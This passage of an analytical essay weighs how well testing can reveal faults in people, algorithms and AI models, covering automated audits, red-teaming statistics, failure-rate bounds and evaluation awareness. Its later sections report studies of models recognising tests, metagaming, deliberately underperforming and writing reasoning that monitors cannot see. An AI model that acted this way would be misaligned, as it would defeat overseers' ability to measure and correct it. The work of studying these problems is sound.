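Mullainathan says the résumé study resembled "a complex covert operation" and took months of work before there was any data to analyse. He calls the second study a statistical exercise that needed neither stealth nor resourcefulness. He doesn't say how long it took, and it depended on three years of patient records that somebody else had already collected.

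The two cases differ even more in what could be fixed. Nobody knew which employers were at fault, and Mullainathan thinks the usual remedy, training people to notice their unconscious biases, has a modest effect at best. The researchers who studied the algorithm contacted its manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal risk scores, the Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only what the software predicted, to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This version was still a prototype when the paper came out, with the improvement planned for a later round of development.

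Doctors had not corrected the scores nearly as well. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### What made the algorithm an easy subject

In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a talk he gave before the column, Mullainathan (2019) argued that a researcher can't rely on a manager who reviewed Brendan's résumé to say what he would have done had the name been Jamal, because the manager may lie or may not know. With an algorithm, the researcher can change the name and look at the output.

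The researchers found the bias in the health software by comparing its scores with what later happened to the patients, which required medical records that the software never used. Race was not among the software's inputs, so there was no entry to change from White to Black. A tester who tried the equivalent of swapping the names would have found nothing and might have declared the software fair.

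Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that experiments on people can underestimate discrimination when they change a name, because few other aspects of something as complicated as ethnicity are as easy to change. Tests of the payments model have the same problem. The tester can easily add or remove a sentence about auditors, but it is much harder to vary "a workplace where nobody cares about the rules", which a real model might pick up from the tone of a thousand old emails.

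The method that did find the bias also works on people, if someone has kept records of their decisions and the results. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of unjustified disparities that applies to both people and machines. It would flag hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not the decision-maker considered group membership. So part of the contrast Mullainathan draws comes from whether decisions are recorded, and hospitals keep unusually good records.

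Even allowing for this, the software had a considerable advantage over a person as a test subject. It applied one fixed rule to every patient, so a fault found in the data was a fault in the software itself, and the same correction would work everywhere. The researchers could also train three versions that differed only in what they predicted, which nobody could do with a human manager. The Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% when the software predicted total cost to 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

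*Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) makes a more general version of the argument. Algorithms must be specified far more precisely than human decisions usually are, which makes it possible to examine parts of the decision that would stay hidden in a person. Somebody has to write down exactly what a risk score predicts, whereas a manager who says he wants "the best candidate" never has to say what he means by best, and may not be able to. Mullainathan co-wrote the paper, so it develops his argument more than it confirms it.

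The four think that algorithms as people apply them today can increase the risk of discrimination, and that "the right changes to legal and regulatory systems" could make discrimination easier to detect. In his column, Mullainathan proposes specific changes. Firms would have to store the inputs to their algorithms carefully, including the data they used to build and test them, and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors would examine the records. He compares this to the record-keeping that financial markets already require. The health software shows why he wants these rules. It could be tested for bias, but it went into use without that test. By industry estimates, tools of its kind were scoring about 200 million Americans a year, and its makers had apparently not noticed the bias until outside researchers, with rare access to its inputs, outputs and objective, told them.

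The software was also easy to test because it could not change its behaviour for a test. It took in claims data and returned a number, which would have been the same whether the request came from a hospital or a researcher. Nothing in a list of diagnoses could have revealed that a study was under way. The researchers therefore never had to wonder whether the software was scoring patients differently because it was being studied. A present-day model, however, processes the whole situation, including anything odd about it, and some models can recognise a probable test.

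A model like the one handling payments is harder to check than the software in two other ways. The software produced a single number, which researchers could compare with a measure of the patient's later health. With a model, somebody has to read its emails, payments and explanations and judge whether they amount to misconduct. The software also had a written objective. Developers write down how they reward a model in training too, but a model rewarded for satisfying its users may have learned to be useful or to flatter them, and researchers can't tell which from the written objective. Mullainathan's maxim that one should ask exactly what an algorithm predicts has no equally precise equivalent for such a model.

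Rerunning even simple software has limits as a test, as Mullainathan's talk illustrates with a study of bail. He and his colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants in New York would commit crimes if judges released them before trial, then ran it on the judges' past cases to see what it would have done. Judges released 74% of defendants. The study estimated that the algorithm could have released the same share with about a quarter less crime, or kept crime at the same level with about 40% fewer people in jail. A version that had to release equal shares of each race kept nearly all the gains. But although the researchers could rerun the algorithm as often as they liked, they had to estimate what the defendants whom judges kept in jail would have done if released, because nobody knows.

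The payments firm has the same problem. It can replay the day the supplier changed its bank details, but if the model phones the supplier this time, somebody has to make up the supplier's side of the call.

### Audits run by other models

Increasingly, another model invents the test situations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool anyone can download. It runs automated audits like those Jan Leike describes, with one model as auditor and another as judge.

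A researcher using Petri starts by writing a short instruction in ordinary language, perhaps asking the auditor to find out whether an assistant in a finance department will hide a loss from its manager. The auditor writes the background instructions for the model being tested, plays the manager and anyone else who sends a message, and makes up the results when the model searches a file or tries to move money. If a line of conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back several turns and try a different one, and the model will have no record of the abandoned attempt. When the conversation ends, the judge scores the transcript for things like deception, flattery and attempts to gain power.

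In its first trial of Petri, Anthropic used 111 such instructions on 14 models from several developers. Some of the results would have been very hard to get from people. In one group of scenes, the model discovered that its employer was doing something wrong and had the means to report it. Anthropic then replaced the wrongdoing with something harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. Some models still sometimes tried to report it, apparently because they were responding more to the familiar elements of a corporate misconduct story than to any harm. Someone who had seen only the scenes with real wrongdoing might have concluded that the models were acting out of conscience.

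Petri is built for exploring, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one particular behaviour occurs. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a model works out what would count as an instance of it. Bloom then generates many different scenes meant to bring it out, runs them and scores each one. Anthropic's first results covered four behaviours in 16 models. The main measure was the share of scenes in which the judge gave the behaviour at least 7 out of 10.

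A model that conceals losses in 20% of the scenes wouldn't necessarily conceal 20% of the losses it encountered in real work, because the tool wrote the scenes to make concealment likely. The figure is more useful for comparing two models, or one model before and after retraining, since both can be tested on the same scenes.

The judge also makes mistakes. Anthropic had people score 40 of Bloom's transcripts and compared the results with scores from several candidate judges. The best judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the second best 0.75. Those correlations are high by the standards of personnel psychology, but they only measure agreement about which transcripts look worse, and the human readers could be wrong too.

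Even a good judge has trouble with rare behaviour, for the same reason that polygraph examiners have trouble with spies. If a model diverts a payment in 1 run in 1,000, there will be about 10 real cases in 10,000 runs. A judge that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones will flag 9 of them along with about 100 innocent transcripts, so only about 8% of the flagged runs are real. The firm is still much better off than the Department of Energy was, because a person can read all 109 flagged transcripts in a few days and see which payments were diverted. The agency had no comparable record of what its employees had done. The case the judge missed is among the other 9,891 transcripts, which nobody is likely to read.

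A better check is to run the audit on models with known habits. Anthropic tried Bloom on ten models that researchers had deliberately given odd habits, and it distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. In the tenth case, a closer look suggested that the ordinary model had the habit to about the same degree. This is some evidence that an audit would give different results for a bad model, at least when the model isn't trying to hide its behavior. An employer can't easily check an integrity questionnaire this way, because it would need known embezzlers to answer as if they were applying for the job.

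### Searching for the worst case

The results of red-teaming need reading in a different way. Write f(s) for the chance that the model misbehaves in situation s, and w(s) for the share of real work that situation s makes up. The overall failure rate in real work is then

F = Σ w(s) × f(s)

with the sum running over every situation the model will meet. Testers who draw situations in proportion to w(s) can estimate F by counting failures. Red-teamers ignore w(s) and look for the situation where f(s) is highest.

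Suppose a red-teamer spends a week trying to get the payments model to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Her first 400 messages fail and the 401st succeeds. The model's failure rate isn't 1 in 401, because she didn't draw the messages at random and she used what she learned from earlier ones to write later ones. With the same model, a more experienced colleague might have succeeded on the tenth attempt, and a less persistent one might have given up at 300.

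She can measure a narrower rate by sending the successful message to 1,000 fresh copies. If 700 of them pay, f(s) is about 0.7 for that message. In ordinary correspondence the wording might never come up, so it would add almost nothing to F, but a fraudster who knows about it will send nothing else. When someone chooses situations to make the model fail, w(s) shifts towards those where f(s) is high, and an average over ordinary working days is close to useless.

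Copying and resetting help fraudsters as well. A fraudster with access to the same model can practise on his own copy until he finds a trick that works, then use it on the firm's copy, which has no record of him. The trick will probably also work on other firms that use the same model in a similar way, whereas a firm's hundred human bookkeepers would have different weaknesses.

When a red team finds nothing, how much that tells us depends on how hard and how well it looked, which is difficult to quantify. Developers can get some idea of the team's skill by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the team finds it, but only for the kinds of faults somebody thought to plant. Even with sampling, where the number of trials is known, a result of zero failures needs careful interpretation.

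The two methods work best in alternation. A red team finds a message that works, and the testers vary it one detail at a time to find which feature matters. They then search real correspondence to see how often that feature appears. If it is a mention of a dying relative, which many real messages may contain, the firm may have a larger problem than its red team first thought.

### What testers may do to a model

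Employers don't test a bookkeeper by falsely telling her that her child is in hospital and then asking her to approve a payment in a hurry, because this would be cruel and she would probably sue. Testers routinely do the equivalent to AI models. They invent emergencies, impersonate colleagues and tell the model that someone will shut it down, and no law like the Employee Polygraph Protection Act prevents this.

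This freedom is an advantage only if using it is acceptable, which depends on whether models have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Nobody knows whether they do. What a model says about suffering is poor evidence either way, because it learned how people talk about suffering from human writing, and its developers can train it to affirm or deny that it suffers.

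If models do have moral status, running thousands of copies could be a moral problem. Frightening one person with a staged scene is unkind, and running the same scene ten thousand times on a model might frighten ten thousand subjects. The red-teamer who repeats one successful message 1,000 times would need a better justification than a more precise estimate of f(s). Resetting the model removes its memory of the episode, but that doesn't obviously help, since most people wouldn't think it fine to hurt someone who was certain to forget.

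The usual rules for research on people would also be awkward to apply to AI systems. Researchers who deceive volunteers normally tell them the truth afterwards, but explaining a test to a copy of a model achieves little if the tester then deletes that copy. A developer could ask a model whether it consents to the tests, but training would have shaped its answer, and a model that knows exactly which tests are coming is a worse test subject.

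The advantage would shrink but not disappear. Most staged situations are dull. A model that checks invoices for ten thousand simulated days is doing its ordinary work, and if that harms it then so does the real job. Testers could use distressing scenes only for questions that milder ones can't answer, and stop once they have enough runs. Even harsh tests may well be justified, as some would argue, when the alternative is to release a dangerous system to the public. But people make the same kind of argument for experiments on animals, where researchers have to weigh the harm against what they expect to learn, while someone testing an AI system can at present usually order another thousand runs without justifying them to anyone.

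Another objection, which doesn't depend on moral status, is that people mostly refrain from deceiving one another because deception spoils later cooperation, and that the moral feeling grew up around that practical fact. A standard illustration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, round after round. A player scores higher in any single round by defecting, but both players do better if both keep cooperating. One well-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Anyone who defects against a ten-line program playing tit for tat will lose its cooperation in the next round, even though the program can't feel betrayed.

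A single copy of a model can't retaliate after a reset, because it doesn't remember the last round, but later models can still learn a good deal about how people treated earlier ones. Researchers publish their tests, and developers train later models on text that includes those publications. That text may include accounts of developers inventing emergencies, making offers they don't intend to honour and claiming that a simulation is real.

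This would matter when a developer needed a model to believe something true. Suppose the payments firm discovers a real fraud and tells the model to freeze every outgoing transfer, including one that a hospital is waiting for. If the model has good reason to think that such urgent messages are usually staged, it may ignore the instruction or try to work out what the tester wants to see. A developer might also want to offer a model something in return for admitting to a fault, such as a promise not to delete it, but the model would have no reason to accept if it had no grounds for believing the promise.

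It is hard to say how much damage deception does. The argument that it does damage assumes that a model's conduct depends on what it expects of people. A model that follows instructions in a fixed way would be no less cooperative after reading about a thousand staged emergencies. The argument is stronger for systems that plan ahead and have aims of their own, which are also the systems that testers would most want to deceive.

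A developer could try to limit the damage by reserving one channel for true messages, such as a phrase that it keeps secret from outsiders and never uses in a test. Testers would have to resist the temptation to use the phrase even once. They would also have to give up some of their most interesting experiments, including any on what a model does when it is certain the situation is real.

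## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the payments model handles 10,000 simulated invoices without a serious mistake, and suppose it behaves the same way in tests as at work, which may not be true of some models. The firm wants to know how often the model will fail in real use, and the test record is consistent with other answers besides "never". A model that diverts one payment in 20,000 would have about a 61% chance of completing a test of this length without diverting any.

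### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails in any one run, and assume that the runs are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. This gets smaller as p gets bigger, and at some point a clean record would be too lucky to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

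Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 clean runs is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 1 in 20 tests of this length would come out clean. The approximation is a little rough for short tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%.

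Even with a failure rate of 0.03%, a model that does a million tasks a day could fail 300 times a day. To get the bound on that rate down to one in ten million, the firm would need about 30 million clean runs, and even then it couldn't rule out a failure every ten days.

A bookkeeper might make 3,000 decisions a year. At a failure rate of 0.03%, she would make about one serious mistake a year, which many firms would tolerate. Thirty million trials would take her 10,000 years, but nobody needs such a tight bound on her failure rate, because she will make only about 120,000 decisions in a forty-year career.

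So the number of tests alone is a misleading measure of how well a firm knows its model, and it makes more sense to compare the tests with the work that follows. Three months' probation covers about 750 of the bookkeeper's decisions, a quarter of those she will make in a year. Ten thousand test runs equal about 15 minutes of work for a model that does a million tasks a day.

### From a bound to a belief

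The rule of three says which failure rates a clean record makes implausible, but it doesn't say how likely the model is to fail tomorrow. For that the firm has to start from some opinion about the model and revise it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone who begins with no opinion at all should conclude. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

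t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50:50. If we count runs instead of hours, the payments model has about a 1% chance of completing its first million tasks without a failure after 10,000 clean test runs.

That harsh conclusion assumes no prior opinion at all. A firm that already has good reason to think serious failures are very rare can be much more confident, but most of its confidence then comes from that prior opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and is prepared to test it for a thousand. She essentially has to believe the system has those odds before she starts testing.

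She might base that belief on the developer's record with earlier products. On similar assumptions, if a development method has worked n times out of n, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight good models in a row would make the ninth about 90% likely to be good, provided it is the same sort of product made in the same way. That is useful to know, but it is far less certainty than someone would want before trusting the ninth model with a nuclear reactor.

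Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers someone undecided about whether a model does harm at a certain rate or half as often. The test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known public benchmark. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean record is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it provides almost no evidence about faults this rare. Even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher one is below about 14 in a million.

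A few well-designed scenes could provide more evidence than weeks of routine invoices, so longer tests are not the only remedy. Imagine a staged temptation that a bad model would fall for 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If a model resists it once, the odds that the model is good rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results on ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence, if a bad model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a good one on one in 2,000. The figures of 90% and 10% are only illustrations, and I don't think anyone should assume that real tests separate good models from bad ones so sharply.

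### What engineers found about aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. The size of aircraft fleets helps justify such a strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even with one critical failure per billion flying hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

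Butler and Finelli found an exception that suits AI systems fairly well. Flight software takes in new data ten times a second or more, so a test can hardly run faster than a real flight. But if a system acts rarely and testers can simulate each action quickly, they can compress years of use into days. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years of testing to meet the same standard, while one that receives one input a month would need 16 days.

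The payments model is partly like this. If a simulated invoice takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the model can process 30 million in three and a half days. At ten cents per invoice, the test would cost $3 million, which is too much for most firms but affordable for a developer with thousands of customers.

Somebody still has to decide whether the model handled each invoice correctly, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than the run itself. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They now questioned whether the simulation and the method of judging its results were sound. A judge that misses a random tenth of failures only raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 3.3/n. But if the judge never recognises one kind of fraud, even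 30 million clean verdicts provide no evidence about how the model handles that kind.

Testers can lower a system's failure rate by finding and fixing faults, but the gains tend to shrink as testing continues, which makes a very low rate hard to reach. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. By its 40th failure, it had run for 6,380 units of time, and they estimated that it would run for about 289 units between failures. By the 130th, testing had taken nearly 12 times as long, but the estimated time between failures was less than four times as long. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need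 another long clean run to be confident that it hasn't.

Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need about 5 billion miles, or 225 years, to show a statistically significant difference. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million clean miles could put an acceptable upper limit on their rates.

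No human driver could pass the test for deaths either. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need 27,500 years to complete it. We know the death rate for human drivers because Americans together drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and we license each new driver on the assumption that he is roughly like the others. A new driving system doesn't belong to a population with a known death rate, but its developer can pool the miles of every car that runs the same version.

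Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. In aviation, engineers supplement testing with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for present AI. They would rather surround an AI system with simpler components that check it, so that less depends on the AI itself. Approving ordinary invoices is probably an everyday risk in their sense, but controlling the payments of an entire banking system is not.

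### Learning more from each run

The rule of three counts each run only as a pass or a fail. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because the model calculates a probability for each word it might write next. Testers with access to those probabilities can work out how likely the model was to give a particular bad answer, even when it gave a good one. An employer can't similarly measure how close a bookkeeper came to taking a bribe she turned down.

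Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a test is too small to show. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then take the ten queries with the highest values and extrapolate to a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds. From the statistics of extreme values, they expect that for large n

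−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from those ten queries.

Suppose testers give the payments model 1,000 messages. The riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing a fraudulent payment, and the tenth riskiest has a chance of one in 100 million (10^−8), so the test will almost certainly contain no failures. Going from the tenth riskiest message to the riskiest, which is ten times rarer, multiplies the exponent by three quarters. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 messages will have about a 1 in 32,000 chance (10^−4.5) of producing a fraudulent payment, and the riskiest of a million will have about a 1 in 340 chance.

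In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some must have been badly wrong. The forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

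Many of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence, though it can give the same harmful instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled complete answers repeatedly. Their predictions of whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about which action to take, where some options would give the model more power or keep it from being shut down. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

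The method assumes that the queries in the test and in real use come from the same source. The experiments used larger sets of generated queries in place of a real deployment. These sets were never more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and the simulated users didn't adapt to the model's answers. A developer who went from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be extrapolating a thousand times further than the experiments did. Ten queries are also very few to base a forecast on, and a test may not include the kind of query that causes the worst failures.

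Another approach is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of the model and sampling its answers. Each harmful answer is weighted by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe one, so an answer that is 1,000 times less likely from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Five hundred clean samples from the original model would only have put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate.

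*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the same idea to much rarer failures, on the grounds that with a billion users running agents continuously, even one-in-a-billion failures would happen often. The unsafe version must be able to fail in every way the original might. If the original would disguise a theft as a refund and the unsafe version always steals openly, the estimate will miss the disguised thefts. The first method also gives the risk for a particular query, so testers still need to know which queries the model will receive.

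### Testing the work the model will do

All these bounds apply to real use only if testers sample each situation as often as it comes up there. Suppose 2% of real invoices come with an urgent change of bank details, the model mishandles half of those, and the testers didn't think to include any. The real failure rate is 1%, but 10,000 clean runs would suggest that it is below 0.03%.

Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another, and that nobody could calculate its reliability in one environment from a result in another. The same applies to driving. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one member worked out from a version of Kalra and Paddock's graph that a million miles might be enough to compare crash rates. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that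 the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million sunny miles in Arizona, for example, wouldn't show how safely the cars drive in Boston in February.

The firm could draw its tests at random from last year's real invoices. The mix of cases would then be roughly right until its suppliers or its business changed. It could also include extra cases of a risky kind and give each one less weight in the total, if it knew how common they really were. Neither method works well against fraudsters, who will choose whatever the model handles worst.

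The runs have to be independent as well. If testers write 50 scenarios and run each one 200 times, the 10,000 runs cover only 50 situations. The testers will learn a lot about how the model behaves in those 50, but it might still reliably fail in as many as 5.8% of the situations they could have written. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about robot trials that share the same equipment or operator.

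### One fault in a thousand copies

A firm can know its failure rate and still not know whether its losses will be spread out or come all at once. Suppose one company employs 1,000 clerks and another runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each clerk or copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a $10,000 mistake on any given day. The clerks make their mistakes independently. The copies share a fault, so when something external triggers it, such as an odd date format in a bank's update, they all make the mistake on the same day.

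| | 1,000 independent clerks | 1,000 copies with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Days with no mistakes | 37% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 mistakes, $60,000 | 1,000 mistakes, $10 million |

With 250 working days a year, the second company has about a 92% chance of losing $10 million in a day at least once in ten years. The first company can treat its mistakes as an ordinary running cost, but the second will probably see nothing wrong for years and may then go bankrupt from a single day's losses.

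The shared fault also makes a clean record weaker evidence than it seems. After a year, the second company has a 78% chance of having seen no mistakes. It might count 250,000 days of work by its copies and conclude from the rule of three that the daily failure rate is below 0.0012%. The true rate is about 80 times higher. For this fault, the company has had only 250 trials, one for each day.

Real cases fall between the two columns. Copies at different firms have different instructions and see different invoices, so a fault need not appear in all of them on the same day. Clerks have the same training and may all be fooled by the same convincing email. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than one would expect if their faults were independent.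 Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so versions with nothing else in common tend to fail on the same ones.

The firm may want a different model to check the first one's payments. The frauds that fool one model are probably the difficult ones, so the other is more likely than usual to miss them too. If each model misses one fraud in 1,000, the firm can't multiply the two rates and conclude that both will miss only one in a million, because that assumes their misses are independent. A second model can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several different versions makes software somewhat more reliable than using one.

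Optimists reply that a shared fault needs to be found and fixed only once. Quintin Pope's argument for spending $50 million on controlling one AI system relied on the same fact, and the arithmetic in this example supports them. Over ten years, the clerks' mistakes cost the first company about $25 million, and correcting one clerk does little to improve the other 999. If the second company permanently fixes its fault after the first bad day, its expected loss is about $9 million. The loss could be much smaller if the fault first appears in a single copy at another firm and the developer corrects it before it affects the other copies.

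Correcting every copy at once works well for mistakes that somebody notices quickly and the company can tolerate once. A single change could also largely correct the health-care software that underrated Black patients' needs, but nobody noticed the fault until outside researchers found it. A model that diverts small sums into plausible-looking accounts could also go unnoticed for a long time, in every firm that uses it. When the developer sends out a correction, any new fault in it will reach every copy too.

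## When a system can tell a test from real use

The arithmetic on clean runs assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as at work. A similar assumption failed badly with Volkswagen's diesel engines. In his Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky recalls that in 2015 American regulators found that the company had programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Repeating the laboratory test, however many times, would not have revealed the problem.

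Volkswagen had to program its engines that way on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use as a side effect of its training. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that if its behaviour does change, it can change in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. So a payments model that diverts money in a scenario it recognises as fake hasn't necessarily shown that it would steal in real use.

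### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real task or assessed the model, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

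They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1, the same scale the National Research Council used for the polygraph. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Opus 4.6 recognized tests about as accurately as the hypothetical polygraph in the committee's example detected spies.

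Needham and colleagues did the first large study of this kind in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that scores across nine models reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks. Small differences between the two studies mean little. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use.

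A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted. That limit assumes that the question itself doesn't suggest a test and that the model answers honestly. They say nobody has yet tested the honesty assumption.

Another method is to count how often a model writes in its chain of thought, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of runs in some tests. Such counts are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

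Researchers can also train a probe to tell test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) did this with one large open model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 15 models from four families and found that the signal grew with model size along a fairly regular curve. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated the two kinds of prompt in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. A probe can succeed because tests read differently from ordinary requests, so these results don't show that the models use the difference.

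### How it grew during one training run

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that evaluation awareness had increased during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines how this happened. The increase came during a period of reinforcement learning that was meant only to make the model more capable and included no alignment scenarios. Over that period, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model's chain of thought mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

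Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the mentions of tests are part of a broader habit they call metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about who might be grading or monitoring it, whether or not it believes it is in a test. The habit may help a model earn reward on many kinds of task, in which case training by reward would tend to strengthen it even if no developer wanted that.

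Later safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing about the grader, and OpenAI is still working on how to tell which. In a quiz where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour, here mostly deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. So thinking about oversight doesn't reliably make a model behave better in tests.

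The system cards of 2026 suggest that models are still becoming more aware of being tested. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports awareness in about 29% of transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's main measure, but according to the review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, data from Petri showed the opposite and Anthropic decided that Petri was wrong. A critic argues in *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* that the card still underestimates the problem, partly because monitors can't see reasoning that the model never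 writes down.

That criticism may apply even more to newer models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that, of the models it has tested, Mythos 5.1 is among the best at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, a future system card that reported fewer mentions of tests in a model's reasoning would be hard to interpret.

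### Suppressing the recognition

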